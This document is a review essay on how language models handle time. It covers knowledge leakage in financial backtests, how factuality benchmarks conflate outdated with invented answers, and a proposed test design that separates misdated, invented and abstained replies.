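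In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested all three safeguards on 2,226 US financial facts from 1999 to 2026: economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Using their benchmark, FinDendro, they asked models for each value in a multiple-choice question, then repeated the question with every value listed twice, once as something the model knows and once as a guess. They tracked correct answers and claims of knowledge by quarter to find where each ends, instead of asking directly when a fact became known. A final version of the question adds "Assume that today is" and a date just before the month in question.

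A model could often be right by repeating last month's figure, so the researchers measured knowledge only on 1,340 facts where this fails or where the question is about an interest-rate decision. Guessing would get about 27% of them right. GPT-5 got 76% right, but the published breakdown implies that it claimed to know only about 45%. It claimed to know 38% of the full set of 2,226 facts, so comparing that figure with the 76% would overstate the gap.

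Removing the facts that a model claims to know doesn't make a backtest safe. When GPT-5 said it didn't know a fact, it still answered correctly 75% of the time if the fact came from the period it knew about, compared with 33% if the fact came from later. For instance, it said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct price, 55.51, from four options. This need not be dishonest, because recognizing a price is easier than recalling it. But a backtest would still count the answer as a successful forecast.

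Setting a past date mostly changed what the models claimed:

| | Claims to know the outcome, no date → past date, % | Right, no date → past date, % | Right with past date, inside known period, % | Right with past date, after known period, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 → 1 | 76 → 75 | 83 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 → 46 | 44 → 43 | 45 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 33 → 4 | 43 → 44 | 48 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 → 0 | 41 → 41 | 51 | 29 |

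GPT-5's 39% after its known period is a rough guide to how well it forecasts without memory. The 83% would badly overstate how well a strategy based on its predictions would do in the future.

A model's stated cutoff may not match where its knowledge ends. Llama's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. Qian and colleagues recommend measuring where a model's knowledge ends and testing only on later periods, leaving a margin after that point.

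The boundary measured for Llama may still be too early, because the test covers exact monthly figures. A model that can't pick out those figures may still have learned that inflation rose sharply in 2022, which is enough to help a trading strategy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends the model's release date as a safer limit.

### Instructions

Ding and colleagues found less leakage when they instructed the model to use only information from before a date than when they instructed it to assume that today was that date. Putting the restriction before the question also worked better than putting it after. FinDendro used the weaker wording, so its results may understate how much instructions can reduce leakage.

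Stronger wording isn't reliable either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether quarterly US growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 98% of the time for quarters after 2010, but only 40% of the time for quarters after its real training cutoff, though there were few of these. Instructions work worst when the later fact affects the answer indirectly, as the pandemic does in the Olympics example. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, the instructions succeeded on about 83% of direct questions about changed facts but only 19% of indirect ones.

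In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) test for this problem by giving a model the same economic data and the same instruction to ignore later knowledge, and changing only the date it should treat as today. The forecast should stay the same, but no model they tested passed.

### Filtering

Researchers can instead try to remove the details that trigger a model's memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in transcripts of investor calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Checking a model's written reasoning for later facts doesn't work well either. In the Metaculus experiment, over 98% of the reasoning passed such a check, yet the models kept their advantage on older questions.

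Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, filter the memory itself. At each step, their method computes the model's scores for the next token twice, once from the financial data and once from a prompt that asks the model to recall what happened. It then combines them as

$$(1 + \alpha)\, s_{\text{data}} - \alpha\, s_{\text{memory}}$$

where $\alpha$ is larger when the model seems unusually sure about that share on that date. Average returns for 2010–2020 fell by up to 67%, depending on the model, while returns for 2025 changed little for the three larger models. This is the pattern one would expect from removing memory, but nobody knows what the honest returns would have been. The researchers call what they subtract "not a hallucination but an accurate memory of the future". That description fits better here than it does for present-day drift, because the remembered price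 is true for the day in question.

### Training

Ding and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to judge whether an answer was knowable by a given date. Its leakage on event questions fell from 77% to under 1%, but every event in the test came after the date, so a model that had only learned to decline would do as well. The Wikipedia results are more informative. Leakage fell from 22% to 14%, and accuracy rose from 62% to 66%.

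The most direct remedy is to train a model only on text from before the date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoGPT, a series of such models with successive cutoffs. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), the version trained on text up to 1999 correctly named Bill Clinton as the winner of the 1992 US presidential election and got all five later elections wrong, as expected of a model without later knowledge.

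These models are small, however, and have little factual knowledge. ChronoGPT and similar models scored close to chance on FinDendro's facts, both before and after their cutoffs. Making the models larger may not be enough, because there is also less old text to train on. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on historical text, scored 20 to 23 on the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.

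Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are already useful as a baseline. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, told models only the name of a past quarter and asked whether US growth had exceeded 2%. A ChronoGPT model whose training text ends in 2011 reached an AUROC of 0.60 on later quarters, whose outcomes it couldn't know, so a score above 0.5 isn't enough to show memory. Six of seven modern models still beat a version of ChronoGPT that always used text from before the quarter in question.

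But when the researchers used the models to read central-bank documents for a growth forecast, they couldn't detect any benefit from this memory. The estimated gains were a few per cent, and with 50 quarters of data the test could reliably detect only gains of about 9% or more. So even if a model can recall an outcome when asked directly, that memory may not measurably improve a forecast in which it plays only a small part.

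## What does a single correctness score miss?

A model that ignored the date it was given can get the best score in a backtest. Ordinary tests of factual knowledge can also mislead about time. Developers usually report the result as one number, such as the share of questions answered correctly. That number depends on which questions the researchers chose, how old their answer key is, how they label wrong answers, and whether they check anything besides the final answer.

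### Questions with permanent answers

OpenAI's SimpleQA is a widely used set of 4,326 short questions for a model to answer from memory. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, required that the answers never change. Question writers could not ask who Meredith's partner is in the TV series *Grey's Anatomy*, but they could ask who it is in Season 13. They also could not fix a question just by adding "as of 2023". A second person then answered each question and judged whether the answer would stay the same. If that person judged that it would not, the researchers dropped the question.

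Hardly any SimpleQA question is about the present, so outdated answers are nearly impossible. Misdated answers can still occur when a question names a past year. For example, one question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer is Michio Sugeno, and a model that names John Hopfield, who received it in 2009, gives a misdated answer. Nobody seems to have counted how many questions allow such answers. About a third of SimpleQA questions have a date as the answer, such as the day an album went gold. A wrong date there is an error about time but not a misdated answer, since no other year would make it right.

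The successors to SimpleQA mostly keep its approach. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, unclear questions and wrong answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a newer suite from Google, includes 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory. The facts tested must be either static or tied to a stated time, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?"

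That question states the year, so its answer, Bill Clinton, will never go out of date. A model can still fail by naming today's president, so such questions can reveal present-day drift but not outdated answers.

A few changing facts may still get through. One published FACTS example is the search query "cristian mijares record", with the answer 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. Mijares is a boxer, so this answer is permanent only if he has stopped fighting, and a model that gives his record from before his last fight gives an outdated answer. To select difficult questions, the researchers kept only those that none of five open models answered correctly. If those models tended to give present-day answers to questions about past years, this step would have favoured such questions. The published scores don't show whether it did.

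### Answer keys that go out of date

Many older tests include facts that change but keep the original answers. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, asks for the most populated country in the world and gives China as the answer. India overtook China that year, so the answer key now marks "India" wrong and "China" right.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how common this is in five well-known tests. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, searched the web for the current answers in July 2025, and compared these with the keys. The fourth row of this table multiplies the two rows above it:

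| | TriviaQA | BoolQ | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2017 | 2019 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
| Questions whose answers can change, % of test | 2.2 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 19.6 | 11.2 |
| Outdated keys, % of those questions | 37.1 | 63.8 | 24.2 | 36.9 | 28.3 |
| Outdated keys, % of the whole test | 0.8 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 3.2 |

The rates of 24% to 64% that the researchers emphasize apply to a small part of each test. They also counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong under the old answer key. Across eight models, this happened on 8% to 24% of the questions with changing answers. The largest effect on a whole test was for GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA, at about 4.5% of all questions. That could change the order of two models with similar scores, but it wouldn't make a strong model look weak.

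These rates are rough. When people checked 105 of the answers found by web search, about 10% were wrong, and a wrong search result can make a correct answer key look outdated. The 64% figure for BoolQ is especially doubtful because BoolQ has only yes/no questions, so even random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time.

The published rates also imply that about 193 of the questions in Natural Questions with changing answers had outdated answer keys, and that GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to about 192 of them. That is hard to believe of a small model without web access. Part of the explanation may be that Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to extract current answers from Wikipedia, which would make its own answers more likely to match. They used another of the tested models, Qwen 2.5 14B, to decide when a search had found enough information. These two models had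 the highest average rates of current answers marked wrong. Llama 3.2 came out after GPT-4o-mini but had much lower rates, which doesn't fit the researchers' suggestion that outdated keys affect newer models more.

BoolQ also supplies passages to read, and these go out of date too. Without the passage, Qwen 2.5 7B's answers matched the current facts more often than they matched the answer key, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passage, they matched the key more often than the current facts, by 12.2 points. Someone who supplies a passage may want the answer it contains, so this is not clearly a fault in the model.

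All five tests remain in use. In 2024 alone, Natural Questions and TruthfulQA each received more than 1,000 citations.

### One label for every wrong answer

Some tests report a hallucination rate as well as the share of correct answers. A prominent one is AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes under factuality. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain, a language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies with each grade, the two main measures are

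$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. In the first results, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about half of all questions.

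An answer is "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer or differs from it in meaning. One question asks which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law (whether a loss is too distant from the breach to claim for). A model could name a real Privy Council case on the subject from another year, or make one up. Both replies add one to $i$, although a lawyer could find only the first case.

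The label even covers some true answers. One question in the grader's instructions is which version of the software library NumPy introduced a feature. The reference answer is 1.5.0. The instructions describe "1.5" as correct but incomplete, yet grade it as incorrect, so a reply like that raises a model's hallucination rate.

Misdated answers probably make up a small part of this rate. Many of the questions resemble one about the heating value of coke made from coal, where a wrong figure would be wrong at any date. Questions about software versions and legislation are more likely to draw misdated answers. But readers can't check this from the published grades, and the replies themselves wouldn't help much, because models are prompted to give only the answer, without an explanation.

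Researchers have already gained a lot from separating wrong answers from refusals. On another test, *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave a suitable description for 38.8% of the subjects, so a score that counted only correct answers would have rated them the same. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often.

Şenol and colleagues make a similar case for measuring what models do when they can't know the answer. Their measure combines restraint with how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The 14 models they tested scored between 0.31 and 0.81, although nearly all of them could find information in a supplied document. Some of the questions are about events after a model's cutoff, but here too, a model that confidently repeats the last value it learned would get the same label as one that invents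 a value.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In April 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page was 17%. By June it was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards. By the formula, the model must have declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it didn't get right.

### Right answers with wrong dates

A reply can also get full marks while containing an error about time. One question in SimpleQA Verified asks who was governor of Assam, a state in India, from 16 February to 27 May 1949. A model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until 27 May 1950, a year after that period ended. The original SimpleQA grader, also a language model, often gave different grades to the same reply when it contained extra information like this. Haas and colleagues therefore instructed the grader to ignore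 extra information unless it contradicts the reference answer. This should make the grades more consistent, but the reference answer is only a name, so a wrong date can't contradict it and the reply will pass.

TDBench, introduced in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is designed to catch such errors. It starts with database tables of dated facts. A program writes queries that select facts by how their dates relate to another period, using 13 relations such as "before" and "during". GPT-4o turns each query into an English question, and running the query on the database gives the correct answer.

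One question is which president of Brazil left office exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The answer is Michel Temer, whose term ended on 1 January 2019. The researchers tell models to state the dates they relied on, and another language model checks those dates. A reply gets full credit only if it gives both Temer's name and the right end date. In another case, a model correctly named the current monarch of Sweden but gave the wrong date for the start of his reign.

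The main results are for questions about the present, averaged over eight models:

| Subject | Right answer, % | Right answer and right dates, % |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia topics, such as heads of state and athletes | 56.9 | 35.2 |
| Same-sex marriage laws | 83.5 | 40.7 |
| Carbon taxes | 48.2 | 23.1 |
| UNESCO heritage sites | 60.7 | 28.6 |
| Netflix shows | 28.6 | 22.4 |

On the Wikipedia topics, the drop is 21.7 percentage points, so about 38% of the right answers came without the right dates. Checking dates also changes the ranking. GPT-4o gave the most right answers, at 73.9%, but only 48.8% of its replies also had the right dates. Llama 3.1 70B went from 64.6% to 56.7% and took first place. Gemma 2 27B fell from second place to fourth.

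Checking dates can also expose guessing. On marriage laws, the smallest model, Granite 3.1 8B, gave the most right answers, at 90.1%, but only 28.6% of its replies had both the right answer and the right dates. A question about marriage law probably has only a few plausible answers, so a model can often guess the right one, but it is much harder to guess when the law took effect.

An answer that gives the right name but a wrong date is not misdated, because the name is right for the time in the question. But the same error can cause a misdated answer to a different question. King Carl XVI Gustaf of Sweden has reigned since 1973, and a model that puts the start of his reign in 1980 may well name the wrong monarch for 1975.

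TDBench probably overstates how often users would see wrong dates, because its prompt asks for dates that models might otherwise have left out. Its automatic date checks were right about 91% of the time, so checking errors may explain some of the drop. The models tested are also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Still, the method is easy to adopt: Kim, Wang and colleagues added it to an existing benchmark by changing only the system prompt, and the results agreed closely with checks by people. It is also milder than the rule in TIDE, the test on customs documents. A wrong date reduces the score to zero in TIDE, while TDBench reports the answer-only score separately.

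TDBench also includes questions with no right answer, such as which US president left office exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. One model answered "Bill Clinton", who left office on 20 January 2001. It seems to have matched the date in the question without subtracting the half-year. Even with relevant database entries in the prompt, GPT-4o identified only 62% of such questions as having no answer, and Mixtral 8x7B identified 8%.

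### When one number is enough

Simple scoring makes sense for people who will act on an answer without checking it. If they ask who was president in 2011, "Trump" and "Romney" leave them equally wrong about 2011, and it is of little use to them that the first answer is misdated and the second invented.

Simple labels are also easy to produce and reproduce. Wei and colleagues read 300 replies that the SimpleQA grader had marked and disagreed with its marks on only two. Sorting wrong answers by period would require a complete, dated list of past answers. The rates reported for ageing answer keys are doubtful, which shows how easily an automatic check of changing facts can go wrong.

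Researchers also have reasons for leaving out changing facts. All of SimpleQA's questions had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that researchers could fairly compare models trained on text up to that date or later. Calderon and colleagues left out changing facts so that they could compare every reply with a single right answer.

A single score is enough to choose between two models if the test resembles the questions they will answer and they will run without documents. It can also show whether a new model recalls more stable facts than the last one. But a developer can't use it to decide whether to add search or train the model to decline more often. A high SimpleQA score also doesn't show that a model can name the current holder of an office or that it keeps to the year specified in a history question.

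The formula behind the score matters too. SimpleQA's main measure is the F-score. With $n$ for the number of questions a model leaves unanswered, it is

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

A model can raise its F-score, $F$, by guessing whenever its probability $q$ of being right is greater than $F/2$. This is because answering one more question adds $2q$ to the top of the fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom. GPT-4o had an F-score of about 0.38, so any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right would have helped. Wei and colleagues also point out that guessing can raise the score, but they give a higher threshold of 50%.

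Suppose a model can't tell which of the last four US presidents was in office in a given year. A random pick has a 25% chance of being right, so guessing raises the model's expected F-score, even though the answer is misdated three times out of four. The Omniscience Index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and the model would do better to decline. A single score can therefore discourage such guesses even if nobody separates misdated answers from other wrong ones.

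### Tests built for changing facts

FreshQA, which Vu and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes questions about fast-changing facts, and its makers update the answers regularly. This avoids both the narrow choice of questions in SimpleQA and the outdated answer keys that Jiang and colleagues found. In FreshQA's strict grading mode, every statement in a reply must be true and up to date, so a wrong date beside a right name can make the whole reply count as wrong. But the grading doesn't distinguish an outdated name from an invented one, since both count as wrong.

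How long an answer key stays correct depends on how quickly the facts change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) calls a question fast-changing if its answer typically changes within a year, and slow-changing if the answer typically takes several years to change, up to ten. A yearly update is probably enough for most slow-changing questions but will often be too late for fast-changing ones. But frequent updates are expensive. RealTimeQA drew its questions from each week's news, but its updates stopped because writing them by hand cost too much, according to Kim, Wang and colleagues. TDBench needs less work because its questions and answers change automatically when someone updates the database behind them.

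The main tests compare as follows:

| Test | Includes changing facts | Key stays right | Separates outdated from invented answers | Checks dates in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified | rarely, and only for a fixed time | yes | no | no |
| FACTS, questions from memory | if the question states the time | yes, with rare exceptions | no | no |
| AA-Omniscience | some | if updated | no | no |
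| FreshQA | yes | while updates continue | no | in strict mode |
| TDBench | yes | if the database is current | no | yes |

None of these tests scores outdated answers separately from invented ones, although TDBench's tables already contain many of the past values needed to do so. ChronoScope partly addresses this for conversations by counting present-day answers. EvolvingQA, a 2024 test, does something similar for facts that editors have changed on Wikipedia by scoring both the old answer and the new one. However, it tested how an older kind of model learned from new text, not how current chatbots answer questions.

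*ViAdminShift* (2026) applies the idea to current models. It covers Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform and stores the answers from before and after the reform. It also includes places that the reform left unchanged, so researchers can see whether a model has trouble with the change or with Vietnamese geography in general. Because the only outdated answer it stores is the one from just before the reform, an answer from an earlier period would still look made up.

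## How can a test separate misdated answers from invented ones?

A tester needs a dated list of everything that has been true of the subject before calling a wrong answer misdated. To find out whether the model also had the right answer, the tester has to ask again in a way that makes that answer easier to recall. *ViAdminShift* does both, but it includes only one old answer for each place. Several other projects have solved part of the problem.

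### Earlier attempts

In *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024) hand-sorted wrong answers to questions about news from 1987 to 2007, taking 100 from the small Alpaca 7B and 100 from OpenAI's much larger text-davinci-003. Nearly half of Alpaca's wrong answers were plausible, meaning they named the right kind of person or place, and some of these named the predecessor or successor of the right one. The rest included refusals, incoherent text, and correct answers that were more or less specific than the answer key.

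They then described four kinds of temporal error. In a shift, the model gives the answer for a nearby time. Asked which film won seven Oscars in 1994, a model named *Forrest Gump*, which won its Oscars in 1995. In inertia, the model misses the latest change, and in invariance, it gives the same answer for every year. Referencing errors come from relative dates like "4 years ago". On facts from 2010 to 2020, they estimated shifts at 4% to 6% and inertia at 9% to 19% for three models. The same models gave one answer for all years on 21% to 67% of the relations tested.

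These rates don't show how many errors were misdated. A shift counted only if the model named the previous or next value, so an answer that was off by two office-holders was left out. And a model that invented a name and repeated it for every year would count as invariant, although that answer was never true.

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024), in *DyKnow*, asked 24 models 130 undated questions about prominent countries, athletes and organizations, and compared the answers with a dated list of all the past and present values in Wikidata. An answer was correct if it matched the current value, outdated if it matched a past one, and "irrelevant" if it matched neither. GPT-4's answers were 80% correct, 13% outdated and 7% irrelevant, and Llama 2's were 51% correct, 42% outdated and 7% irrelevant. So 65% of GPT-4's errors and 86% of Llama 2's were outdated answers.

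Elbadry and colleagues found a much lower share of outdated answers. On facts that had changed since a model's cutoff, their published counts imply that 14% to 48% of wrong answers named a past holder, depending on the model. Part of the difference may come from the famous subjects that Mousavi and colleagues chose for *DyKnow*. Their scoring also favours outdated answers over invented ones. They asked each question in three wordings and kept the best result, so a question that drew two invented names and one outdated name counted as outdated.

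The labels used by Elbadry and colleagues suit outdated answers better than present-day drift. Suppose a model with a 2023 cutoff names Joe Biden as president in 2011. Biden was in office at the cutoff but has since left, and their rules label such answers to questions about earlier years "stable-confab". The same label also seems to cover names that match nobody.

None of these labels shows whether a model that gives another year's answer can also give the right one. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *CHROKNOWLEDGE*, came closer to showing this by asking about each year separately. One part of their benchmark has 8,330 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2023. They prompted 11 models with five sets of worked examples and sampled answers with and without randomness. A model got full credit for a year only if all the answers it gave without randomness were right.

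A fact is "chronologically known" if the model gets full credit for every year, and "unknown" if it is right for none. It is "cut-off" if the model is right only before or only after a certain year, and "partial known" if the model is right for some years but not others.

This is a demanding test of knowledge because a model can't pass by repeating one name when the correct answer changes over time. But the labels don't depend on what the wrong answers were. In one example, a model correctly said that the footballer Nana Akwasi Asare played for FC Utrecht in 2010 and 2012, but named FC Groningen for 2011. The fact is labeled "partial known" whether or not Asare ever played for Groningen.

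### Asking the same thing three ways

A combined test can borrow most of its parts. The dated lists come from Mousavi and colleagues and from Elbadry and colleagues. Hossain and colleagues and *ViAdminShift* compare questions with and without a date, Atri and colleagues supply the implied dates, and Calderon and colleagues supply a rule for repeated answers. Joining these into one procedure with five outcomes is a synthesis, and nobody seems to have run it yet. It would go like this:

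1. List every value the subject has had, with start and end dates. Allow for several right answers on one date.
2. Choose a date well inside an interval and write three versions of the question. One states the date: "Who was the US president in 2011?" One implies it: an earlier message asks who won Wimbledon in 2011, and the next asks, "Who was the US president then?" The last has no date: "Who is the US president?"
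3. Switch off search. Ask each version eight times in separate conversations, varying the wording.
4. Take the most frequent reply to the version with the implied date as the model's answer, and look it up in the list.
5. If that answer belongs to another period, check the eight replies to the version that states the date. The model has shown the right answer if more than half of them are right.

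The earlier message is about tennis so that it sets the year without hinting at Obama. Each item then gets one of five labels:

| Outcome | Answer when the date is implied | Answers when the date is stated |
|---|---|---|
| Right | true in 2011 | any |
| Misdated, right answer shown | true only at another time | mostly right |
| Misdated, right answer not shown | true only at another time | not mostly right |
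| Invented | matches nothing on the list | any |
| Abstained | none | any |

Repeating the question guards against lucky guesses. A model that picks at random among four presidents has a 58% chance of naming Obama at least once in three attempts, but only about a 3% chance of naming him in five or more of eight. But repetition does not help if the model makes the same guess every time.

A model that fails the dated question may still have stored the fact. It may complete a passage correctly, or answer correctly after thinking, as the models tested by Calderon and colleagues often did. A tester who wants to claim an encoding failure needs those harder checks too.

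The undated version shows the model's default answer. If the answer is "Trump" both there and when the year is implied, the model may have answered the second question as if it were about the present. If the answer is "Trump" by default but "George W. Bush" when the year is implied, answering for the present can't explain the error. A test for outdated answers scores the undated version and uses today's date in the version that states a date.

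In *ViAdminShift*, at least 20 of 67 models had learned about Vietnam's 2025 reform. When asked about old addresses without a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of replies. Adding a post-reform date to the question recovered up to 100% of the answers, depending on the model. A test using only undated questions would make some of these models look as if they had never learned about the reform. Testers should still word questions carefully, because an address in the old format may itself suggest the old map.

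### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model gets 1,000 items. It answers 600 correctly, gives 160 answers that match another period and 180 that match no period, and abstains on 60. When the date is stated, it answers 100 of the 160 correctly.

| Outcome | Items | Share of all items, % |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 60 |
| Misdated, right answer shown | 100 | 10 |
| Misdated, right answer not shown | 60 | 6 |
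| Invented | 180 | 18 |
| Abstained | 60 | 6 |

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, abstain on 60 and get 340 wrong. Both have 60% accuracy, and reporting abstentions separately wouldn't distinguish them. Separating misdated answers from invented ones would, because 47% of the first model's wrong answers are misdated, compared with 6% of the second's (20 misdated and 320 invented).

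It also shows how much a developer could gain from stating the date in every question. Correcting those 100 misdated answers would raise the first model's accuracy to 70%. But adding the date could also make some right answers wrong, so the tester should ask the dated version of all 1,000 items. If 30 of the 600 right answers go wrong, accuracy rises only to 67%. Some of the 180 invented answers may also become right, which would show that the model had the right answer to those questions.

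The 100 items are in their group because stating the date worked. Using the same replies to measure how well stating the date works would be circular, like the recovery rates from Hossain and colleagues. A tester can avoid this by labelling the items with one set of replies and measuring the improvement with a new set.

There were only 160 misdated answers, so the share for which the model showed the right answer is also uncertain. The estimate is 62.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 70%.

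### When a match is only luck

Some of the 160 matches may come from guessing, especially if the former office-holders are famous. A tester can estimate how many by pairing each past holder with a decoy, someone who is about as famous and as closely linked to the post but never held it. For US presidents, the decoys could be losing candidates such as Mitt Romney, John McCain and Al Gore.

A model that guesses among famous politicians should name the decoys about as often as the past presidents. If 40 of the 180 invented answers name a decoy, then about 40 of the 160 misdated answers could be guesses too, leaving about 120 that need another explanation. This correction is rough because it depends on how well the tester matches the decoys to the past presidents.

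Testers can also compare the model's results with its results on facts that never changed. Answers about these facts can't be misdated, so they show how often the model errs for other reasons. *ViAdminShift* makes this comparison more precise by recording changes to a place's province and ward (the smallest unit) separately. For example, the ward of Ngọc Long kept its name but moved from Hà Giang province to Tuyên Quang. If a model gets the ward right and the province wrong, the tester can see which part of the address came from the old map.

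Correct answers need checking too, because a model that outputs "Obama" for every year will be right about 2011. The high rates of invariance in *Temporal Blind Spots* suggest that older models often gave the same answer regardless of the date. Asking about a second date with a different correct answer exposes this problem.

### When the question gives the answer away

In *ViAdminShift*, 849 of the questions whose answer had changed already contained the new ward's name. The researchers removed 779 of these from their main comparison because the model could copy the answer from the question.

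If a test has only an old answer and a new one, a date can also help too much. Anything that moves the model away from the old answer will favour the new one, even if the model doesn't connect that answer with the date. Naming the reform in the question is worse, since it reveals that something changed. The safest cue is a bare date, and the tester should use dates from at least three periods. A model that responds to any past date by naming the previous president will then get some of them wrong.

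A test can also put the wrong year in a question. When Wallat and colleagues moved the year in each question by three years, Alpaca's performance fell by only about 10%. It fell by 40% when they replaced the year with a random one. Many of these questions were about single events, which a model can often identify without the exact year. A right answer to such a question is little evidence that the model used the date.

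### Faults in the list

The label "misdated" is only as reliable as the intervals behind it. For dates near the edge of an interval, either of two rules works if applied consistently. Elbadry and colleagues kept only years in which one person held the post throughout, which excludes a question about the US president in 2009. Van Adrichem and colleagues accepted an answer for a year if it was right on at least one day of that year, so both Bush and Obama are right for 2009.

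Zhao and colleagues point out that the exact date of a change is hard to establish for some facts. Even Vietnam's reform has more than one date, because parliament adopted the new provinces on 12 June 2025 and the new wards began to operate on 1 July. A tester can leave out a few weeks or months on each side of a change.

If a post or property can have several values at once, the tester should accept any of them or ask a question that has only one answer. The Vietnamese reform split each of 441 old wards among two or more new ones. For these wards, *ViAdminShift* therefore includes only questions about the new province, not the new ward.

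Missing dates do more damage, because they can make a right answer look misdated. A missing end date put Carlo Graaff in the Nazi Party in 2022. Park and colleagues fill gaps by carrying the last known value forward. In their example, the record has Cristiano Ronaldo at Manchester United in 2009 and at Real Madrid in 2018, so they fill in Manchester United for 2010 to 2017. He actually played for Real Madrid from 2009 to 2018. A model that correctly answered "Real Madrid" for 2012 would be marked wrong, and its answer would look misdated because the record lists that club for 2018. It is better to leave out years with no recorded value.

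Errors in matching names make misdated answers look invented. Elbadry and colleagues' program treats an ambiguous name as matching nobody. The reply "Bush" could mean either of two presidents, so the program may count it as invented even though both are real. The tester should read a sample of the 180 unmatched replies before calling them invented. For *ViAdminShift*, both authors labelled replies without seeing the program's labels. Agreement with the program, corrected for chance, was 0.91 for one author and 0.89 for the other, where 1 is perfect.

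Asking the model for the dates it relied on, as Kim, Wang and colleagues do, can catch further errors.

### Matching the remedy to the outcome

Hossain and colleagues argue that a preference for the wrong stored answer and a gap in knowledge need different remedies. Evaluators can use the five outcomes to choose between these remedies.

If an answer is misdated and the model has also produced the right one, the simplest remedy is to state the date, though its placement seems to matter. In a follow-up experiment with 80 Vietnamese addresses, the researchers put the current date in the system prompt of 12 models with reasoning switched off. Ten of the models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of replies. With reasoning on and "as of" plus the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Reasoning differed between these two results as well as placement,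 but for most models a date in the question also worked better than the same date in the system prompt. In a conversation, the application could rewrite "Who was the president then?" as a question that names 2011 before passing it to the model.

If the model has not given the right answer, the developer can first let it reason before answering. Another method, from Park and colleagues, adds the model's answers for neighbouring years to the prompt. On general facts, this raised the share of known answers by an average of 2.8 percentage points where the value had stayed the same, but by only about 0.4 where it had changed. When the value is the same in the neighbouring years, the model can copy it from the prompt. The method therefore helps least with facts that have changed, which are the ones that lead to misdated answers.

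When these methods fail, the model needs a dated document or new training. Developers can also edit individual facts in the model's weights. Mousavi and colleagues tested this on four models, using 41 to 60 outdated facts for each. They scored whether the new answer appeared for both the original question and a paraphrase. The MEMIT method scored 33% on GPT-2, 77% on Llama 2 Chat and 83% on GPT-J, while the older ROME scored at most 17% on those three models. An edit that makes "Trump" the current president might also make the model's answer for 2022 wrong, so the tester should repeat the dated questions after editing.

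Looking up every answer costs time and money. Elbadry and colleagues' probe can choose which outdated answers to check, but it needs access to the model's internal states. They also tested a simple rule that needs only the history of the post:

$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho\,(t_q - t_c)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average number of changes per year before the cutoff, $t_c$ is the cutoff and $t_q$ is the date in the question. Two years after the cutoff, a post that changes hands every two years gets a score of 63%, and one that changes every eight years gets 22%. In the simulation that allowed lookups for only 20% of the questions, the rule caught 49% of the outdated answers, fewer than the probe caught but slightly more than the model's uncertainty about its first word did. A developer who can reach a model only through a chat interface could still use the rule.

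For an invented answer, the developer should also check the replies to the dated question. If most are right, stating the date may be enough. Otherwise, the model should look the answer up or decline to answer.

A model may abstain only because the question was unclear. If it answers correctly once the date is stated, the remedy is again a clearer question. If it still abstains, it needs a document to answer from, because training it to answer more often could lead it to invent a name instead.
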